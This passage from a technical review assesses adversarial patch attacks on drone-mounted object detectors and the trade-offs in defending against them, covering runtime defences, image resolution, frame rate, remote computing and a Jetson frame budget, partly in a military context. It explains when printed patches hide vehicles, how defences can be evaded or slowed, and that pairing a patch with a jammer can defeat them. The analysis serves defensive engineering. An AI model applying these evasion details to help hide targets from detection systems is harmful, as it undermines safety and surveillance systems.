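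With no attack, this mode ran at 68.7 frames per second, as fast as the undefended detector. Under attack, it used three or four variants and averaged 13.9 frames per second, or 72 milliseconds per frame. Wu and colleagues compare this with a 100-millisecond deadline for cars. But 72 milliseconds is more than twice a drone's frame budget, and by their timings even a single variant would bring the total to about 33.5 milliseconds. A lower frame rate could still be acceptable during an attack, since a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers only 1.4 metres in 72 milliseconds.

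In an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, the on-demand mode protected the detector almost as well as the continuous version. The attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames with the on-demand mode and 2.5% with the continuous version. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. In a separate test on a moving car with a wide-angle camera, the on-demand mode lowered the success rates of two patches from 75.9% and 71.9% to about 34%.

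On-demand activation fails if the detector never finds the object. In the outdoor test, the patch had no effect from more than 12 metres away, so the program was already tracking the sign when the attack began. A drone may benefit from the same effect, because its camera cannot resolve a patch's details from far away. *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, addresses this weakness of patches in aerial pictures by optimising a single patch to hide objects at many different sizes. If such a patch works from the distance at which a car first becomes detectable, the detector never finds the car, so there is no disappearance to trigger the defence. Wu and colleagues suggest running the variants at regular intervals as a fallback.

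*ARES* (2025) normally runs a fast detector and switches to a certified one, which has a mathematical guarantee against certain patches, only when it detects an attack. Certified detectors are extremely slow. ObjectSeeker, the one in the table above, would take about 1.4 seconds per frame on the Xavier. Running the certified detector only when needed raised the frame rate by up to 8.9 times over ARES's baseline.

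Switching also lets an attacker slow the drone down. Anything that makes a tracked object vanish for three frames activates the slow mode, even if the variants then find the object. If they can't find it, AdROD may run all ten on every frame, at almost 200 milliseconds each, until it stops and issues a warning. A drone therefore needs a fixed limit on the number of variants per frame. ARES includes a scheduling analysis to check whether tasks still meet their deadlines.

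### Comparing the output with half a second ago

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, a defence that looks for a sudden change in the detector's whole output. It calculates the mean squared difference between the current output and the output from half a second earlier. In dashcam videos, this difference averaged 25.5 between two clean frames and 46.9 when the later frame contained a patch.

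If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV computes the gradient of that difference with respect to every pixel to find out which pixels caused the change. It adds up the gradients in each 20×20-pixel square, paints over the squares whose totals stand out and runs the detector again. It uses the new output as a clean reference for later frames.

With YOLOv5 small on a T4, a data-centre graphics card, ADAV lowered the frame rate from 63 frames per second to 56 on clean videos and to 20 on attacked ones. It raised mAP50 under attack from 22% to 36% and lowered mAP50 on clean videos from 46% to 44%.

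To compute the gradients, a drone would have to keep a second, slower copy of the network in memory, because an inference engine normally contains only the forward pass. ADAV would also have to detect much smaller patches than the one Mu used, which covered about 10% of the picture at full size and could hide every object in it. ADAV correctly flagged 95% of frames with patches near full size or larger, but only 52% of those with patches less than 0.8 times the full width. An 11-pixel patch on one car covers 0.03% of the picture and changes the output for a single object, so it would hardly affect the total difference.

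When ADAV misses a patch, it also corrupts its reference, because it stores the output of every frame it classifies as clean. Half a second later, it compares one attacked frame with another and finds them consistent. This is likely to happen when a drone flies towards a patched car, because the patch starts small and grows gradually.

### What a moving camera does to the triggers

Both triggers were designed for cameras on cars, which are fairly steady and surrounded by traffic moving in roughly the same direction. A drone's camera tilts, turns and vibrates. With the 60-degree lens, a tilt of 5 degrees shifts objects near the centre of a 640-pixel picture by about 48 pixels. A car seen from 60 metres is 42 pixels long, so after a sudden tilt its new box may not overlap the predicted one. The tracker could then treat the car as vanished even though the detector has found it.

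ADAV has a bigger problem with motion, because it compares each candidate box with the one from the same grid cell half a second earlier. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. From 60 metres up, everything on the ground shifts by about 92 pixels, or 3 to 12 cells, so the output changes completely even without an attack. ADAV would have to use the drone's gyroscope, speed and height to shift the old boxes to their expected new positions before comparing them. The same correction would help AdROD's tracker, and it takes very little computation when applied to boxes rather than whole images.

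Missed detections would still cause false alarms. Suppose the detector misses each visible object in 10% of frames, independently of earlier frames. The chance that a run of three misses begins at a given frame is 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.09%. At 30 frames per second, a single stop sign would cause a false alarm about every 37 seconds. An aerial scene with 53 objects, the average in VisDrone's training images, would cause about 1.4 per second, and the drone would keep switching into its slow mode.

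Waiting for five misses would reduce this to one false alarm every 70 seconds. In AdROD's outdoor test, the longer wait raised the attack's success rate only from 5.8% to 7.9%. But vibration and motion blur tend to spoil several frames in a row, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice than this estimate. Because blur usually affects the whole picture and a patch on a car hides only that car, a trigger for drones could ignore moments when many objects vanish together, at the risk of missing a patch that hides the whole scene.

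## What robustness is given up for speed

After choosing a detector, a designer can still save time by shrinking the image, processing fewer frames or moving the computation off the drone. These changes can also make an attack more or less effective.

### Image resolution

The length of an object in the picture, in pixels, is:

p = f · L / d

An object of length L at distance d from the camera spans fL/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame 1,920 pixels wide, equivalent to a lens that covers about 88 degrees, a 4.5-metre car at 100 metres spans 1,000 × 4.5 / 100 = 45 pixels. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels wide reduces the car to 15 pixels and a 1-metre-wide patch on its roof from 10 pixels to about 3.

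Using a smaller image saves a lot of time. *SDG-Track* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) timed compiled FP16 versions of YOLO11 on a Jetson Orin Nano. The nano model took 8.3 milliseconds for a 640×640 image and 42 milliseconds for a 1,920×1,080 image, which has five times as many pixels. The large model took 20 and 149 milliseconds, and the extra-large model ran out of memory.

Lower resolution removes detail from both the patch and the car, so its effect on robustness depends on which the detector stops picking up first. In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) photographed vehicles from a drone at three heights, trained YOLOv8 on the images and digitally pasted optimised patches onto the vehicles' roofs. The frames were 1,920 pixels wide, while YOLOv8's default input is 640. The table gives mAP50, with the approximate patch width after shrinking in brackets.

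| Height | No patch | Largest patch | Medium patch | Smallest patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 98.2% | 33.7% (17 pixels) | 34.7% (13 pixels) | 84.2% (10 pixels) |
| 70 m | 98.9% | 10.0% (13 pixels) | 39.9% (10 pixels) | 99.0% (7 pixels) |
| 90 m | 99.1% | 74.5% (10 pixels) | 98.6% (7 pixels) | 98.4% (3 pixels) |

In this experiment, the patch became too small to work before the vehicles became too small to detect. Patches at least 13 pixels wide cut the score by about two thirds or more, while those of 7 pixels or fewer did almost nothing. But the vehicles were still fairly large. Sun and colleagues kept each patch below 40% of the average vehicle's area, so the average vehicle at 90 metres must have covered at least 2,250 pixels, for example 75 by 30. After shrinking, that vehicle would measure 25 by 10 pixels, well above the 15-pixel car in the example. They also resized one patch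 for the greater heights, and a patch optimised for 90 metres might work better there.

For a drone that hovers at 70 metres, low resolution seems like an advantage. With the example lens at 640 pixels, the car spans 21 pixels and the patch fewer than 5. The advantage is less clear for a drone flying towards the car, because resolution changes the distance at which the drone detects the car and the distance at which the patch starts working by the same factor. If the detector needs 10 pixels along the car and the patch needs 10 pixels across to work, then at 640 pixels the drone detects the car from 150 metres and the patch starts working at 33 metres. At 1,920 pixels, these distances are 450 and 100 metres.

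At 20 metres per second, the low-resolution drone therefore tracks the car for 5.8 seconds before the patch takes effect, and the patch then has 1.7 seconds to work. The high-resolution drone tracks the car for 17.5 seconds, and the patch then has 5 seconds. Which resolution is better depends on how well the drone can steer using the car's last known position.

Outdoor tests have produced conflicting results on whether patches work from the air at all. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, a team led from the RAND think tank, fixed printed patches 1.2 metres wide to a jeep in the Californian desert and laid others along its route. They filmed the jeep from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up. No patch worked as intended in any frame against any of four versions of Faster R-CNN,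 and the team concluded that such patches pose no serious threat to overhead detectors.

That conclusion goes too far. In one of their digital examples, scaling the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect, yet they optimised all but one of their patches at a fixed size. Printing made the mismatch much larger, because a patch that represented 48 metres of ground in the satellite images became 1.2 metres of paper. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) varied the scale and rotation during optimisation, and its printed roof patches cut YOLOv3's objectness scores to between 20% and 34% of the normal level. Adding simulated weather to make the patches more robust did not reliably help.

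Designers can also improve the detection of small objects without enlarging the image. Farooqui and colleagues added a fourth head to YOLOv10 nano, with cells only 4 pixels wide, along with other changes. Accuracy on VisDrone rose from 31.8% to 35.1%, but processing time on an Orin Nano rose from 31.2 to 41.2 milliseconds, which is over the frame budget. A finer grid adds no detail to the image, so a patch 3 pixels wide still has only 3 pixels of detail. That might favour the defender, but Farooqui and colleagues tested no attacks.

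### More frames or a better detector

A fast detector gets more chances to find an object. If it finds the object in half of all frames and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one detection in five frames is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

Errors under a patch attack are unlikely to be independent, because the next frame shows the same patch from nearly the same place. Suppose a detector's result in each frame, whether a miss or a detection, has a 0.9 probability of repeating in the next. The detector still finds the object in half of all frames, but the chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 33%, so it finds the object at least once in five frames only 67% of the time. Reaching the 96.9% that five independent frames would give takes 28 frames, almost a second at 30 frames per second.

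A higher frame rate barely helps in this model, because it makes neighbouring frames even more alike. When the rate doubles to 60 frames per second, nine frames cover the time that five did before, and the chance of a detection rises from 67.2% to 67.6%. If errors were independent, it would rise from 96.9% to 99.8%.

The 0.9 is an assumption, because no published test seems to report how strongly misses under attack correlate from frame to frame, though any team with video of a patched car could calculate it. The correlation can be nearly complete, as in AdROD's outdoor test, where the undefended detector missed the patched stop sign in every close-range frame.

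Movement might break the run of misses by showing the patch at a new size or angle. If every patch were as sensitive to scale as the one in the desert team's example, a drone 100 metres away and closing at 20 metres per second would be able to detect the object again in about half a second. Patches optimised for varied views work for longer. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, a 2022 study, tested patches on model aircraft photographed from different angles and distances, and the patches remained effective on most of them. Designers therefore can't count on a slightly different view to restore detection, although a large change of distance probably will.

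Even without an attack, a higher frame rate may not make up for a weaker detector. *A Topology-Aware Spatiotemporal Handover Framework for Continuous Multi-UAV Tracking* (2026) compared YOLO11 models on a Jetson Orin NX limited to 15 watts. The nano model ran at 43 frames per second and the small model at 25.6. But the nano model missed more small objects and its tracks broke up, so the team preferred the small model.

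Wen and colleagues combine a slow detector with a fast tracker to avoid giving up robustness for speed. Their system runs on an Orin Nano and follows small drones from a camera on the ground. YOLO11 large processes about seven full-resolution frames a second on the GPU. Between detections, the CPU tracks a few distinctive points on the target, a method called sparse optical flow. On a public dataset, the system located the target's centre to within 20 pixels in 88.9% of frames, running at 35.1 frames per second. YOLO11 nano with an ordinary tracker did so in 41.2% of frames, at 22.6 frames per second. The preprint still contains a paragraph of placeholder text, which is a reason for some caution about the figures.

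This design could also resist patches better, because optical flow follows points regardless of how the detector classifies them. A patch would have to make the detector fail several times in a row before the tracker drifted off the object. Nobody has tested this, and the tracker can't follow an object that the detector has never found.

A detector can also run faster by computing less on easy images. Moskalenko and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient, Robust, and Adaptive Object Detection in UAV Imagery*, built a small transformer-based detector that skips part of its network when it can. On four processor cores, it ran at 17.8 frames per second with an mAP50 of 77%, compared with 10.6 frames per second and 74% for a fixed version. Pretraining on synthetic noise patterns raised the mAP50 to 80%, but nobody optimised these patterns against the detector, so the gain is little evidence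 of robustness to adversarial patches. An attacker could also slow the detector down, as with other networks that vary their computation.

### Onboard or remote computing

A drone can send its pictures by radio to a computer that runs a much larger model. According to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the most capable models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and therefore a link that an enemy can jam or exploit. Small models avoid the link but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to use both small onboard models and larger remote ones, with the most sophisticated autonomy appearing first on remote computers and a few large, expensive drones.

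GovAI estimates that it will be at least one to three years before most drones can run general-purpose AI that makes complex decisions as capably as today's best models. The gap between the best models and those that fit on a drone is much narrower for detectors, since even YOLO11 large runs on an Orin Nano. A remote computer would have room for a defence that needs many runs per frame, or for a large adversarially trained model.

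It would also keep the model out of any drone that crashes, so an attacker would have to rely on attacks transferring from another model. This protection is only partial, because the Beijing patches transferred well between YOLOv8 variants.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that most unmanned systems become useless when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts their link to the operator. Some drones are already designed to work without that link. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts found that intercepted V2U drones lacked the components for operator control but carried enough computing power to run AI software.

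Sending frames to a remote model adds delay even when the link is undisturbed. Assuming a compressed frame of 100 kilobytes and a link speed of 20 megabits per second, sending the frame takes 40 milliseconds, and the remote model then has to process it and return an answer. A drone that steers 30 times a second has only about 33 milliseconds per frame, so it can't wait for a remote reply on every frame.

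A compromise is to run the small detector on every frame and send only the doubtful frames, or just the doubtful part of each. A 5-kilobyte cutout would take 2 milliseconds on the same link. *CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses edge and cloud models to help a drone navigate, but nobody seems to have tested selective sending as a defence for a detector.

It is hard to decide what counts as doubtful. A borderline score of 0.45 clearly qualifies, but an effective patch pushes the score down to 0.1, and the frame then looks like an ordinary empty road. The drone would have to send cutouts of places where a tracked object has just vanished, as AdROD does when it starts its extra variants, plus a random sample of apparently empty areas. It should also treat a missing reply as no information, because if it took silence to mean the area was empty, an attacker could hide an object by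 combining a patch with a jammer.

### What edge developers plan to measure

GuardAI, a three-year EU project that began in October 2024, develops protections for AI on drones, vehicles and other edge systems. According to its interim report, Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, defences need to work with little computing power and memory, respond quickly and suit different sensors. The report's first results show that the available methods still fall far short of these requirements.

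One of the project's defences, VisionGuard, rebuilds each picture with a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step and is meant to remove the attack with it. On a Jetson Xavier NX, the smallest version took 137 milliseconds for a picture of 32×32 pixels, compared with 4.7 seconds for the standard method. A 640×640 frame has 400 times as many pixels, and the smallest version already took 3.1 seconds on larger photographs of faces.

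On a classifier of aerial scenes, the full-size VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0% to 63.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.1% to 70.9%. It also did well on faces against an attack adapted to the defence, but the report attributes that result to gradient masking, so the score may not reflect real robustness.

The project also pasted simple patterns onto objects in VisDrone images. Plain grey squares of 64 by 64 pixels cut YOLOv5's average precision from 99.3% to 16.5%, slightly more than squares of random colours did. Many VisDrone objects are smaller than that, so the squares probably covered them completely, and lowering the resolution offers no protection against this. The 99.3% score on unaltered images is unusually high, since typical detectors reach only about 30% to 48% on VisDrone. The test scenes may have been especially easy.

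Pikoulis and colleagues plan to test optimised patches, their transfer across detectors and aerial datasets, and the effect of object size and crowded scenes. They also want to check whether detections agree across frames and sensors, and to purify images in a single step. For a drone, the most useful addition would be a measurement of how long the complete pipeline takes at a stated power limit.

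### A frame budget for the Jetson Orin NX

The 16-gigabyte Orin NX is one of the few modules with published times for every step of detection. *Input Resolution Matters* (Zhang, Machida and Carnevali, 2026) timed image preparation, the network and final processing for YOLO11 nano. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) timed three sizes of YOLO11 at four power limits. The two sources report similar times for the nano network, 20.8 milliseconds in the first and 20.2 in the second at 25 watts.

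The defended detector in the table is an adversarially trained nano model with a small patch filter like Pathak and colleagues'. Without the filter, the model should run as fast as the original. The table includes a cautious estimate of 3 milliseconds for the filter. All times are in milliseconds at 25 watts, except in the last row.

| Step | YOLO11 nano | YOLO11 small | Defended YOLO11 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
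| Preparing the image | 2.0 (measured) | 2.0 (assumed) | 2.0 (assumed) |
| Patch filter | – | – | 3.0 (assumed) |
| Network | 20.2 (measured) | 35.7 (measured) | 20.2 (assumed) |
| NMS and output | 3.2 (measured) | 3.2 (assumed) | 3.2 (assumed) |
| Tracking and steering | 3.0 (assumed) | 3.0 (assumed) | 3.0 (assumed) |
| Total | 28.4 | 43.9 | 31.4 |
| Total at 40 watts | 18.9 | 24.1 | 21.9 |

At 25 watts, both nano versions fit the frame budget of 33.3 milliseconds and the small model does not, but the defended nano version has little margin. Zhang and colleagues found that the times vary from image to image, and the standard deviations of the steps combine to about 1.8 milliseconds if the steps are independent. If the total time follows a normal distribution, about one frame in seven would be late with the defence, compared with one in 250 without it.

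Preparing an image takes 2.0 milliseconds if it arrives at 640 by 640 pixels, but took 6.9 milliseconds when the software had to shrink it from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Taking 6.9 milliseconds would use up all the time the undefended nano model has left.

At 40 watts, even a small model with adversarial training and the filter would take about 27 milliseconds, so the designer could use both the larger network and the defence. This would draw up to 15 watts more from the battery.

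Compiling the network may achieve the same without extra power, since both sets of measurements were made in PyTorch, which is normally used for training. *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) reports that compiling a fruit detector to FP16 on an Orin Nano Super cut the network's time from about 29 milliseconds to 6.2, and that INT8 gave almost no further gain. The whole process, including preparation and output, still took 13 to 15 milliseconds. Even if compilation only halved the network's time on the Orin NX, the defended small model would fit at 25 watts, taking about 29 milliseconds.

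If the designer has to choose among the three versions as timed, the undefended nano model suits a search for missing people or a long patrol in which nobody is trying to hide. It stays within the budget even at 10 watts, where the network takes 22.9 milliseconds. The small model suits traffic monitoring from a hovering drone. It processes only about 23 frames per second, but the delay does little harm when the drone isn't moving. Its mAP50 on VisDrone is 41.6%, compared with 37.6% for the nano model.

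The defended nano model suits a drone that guards a site at low height, where a patch appears large enough in the image to work and intruders have a reason to use one, but it would detect fewer objects without patches. If adversarial training lowered its clean mAP50 by a third, as it did for some compact detectors on driving scenes, the score would fall to about 25%. Suppose it scored 18% under attack and the undefended model scored 5%. The defended model would then have the higher average score only if more than about half of all objects carried a patch. That average is a poor measure for a guard drone, however, because the few people who carry a patch are the ones it most needs to detect.
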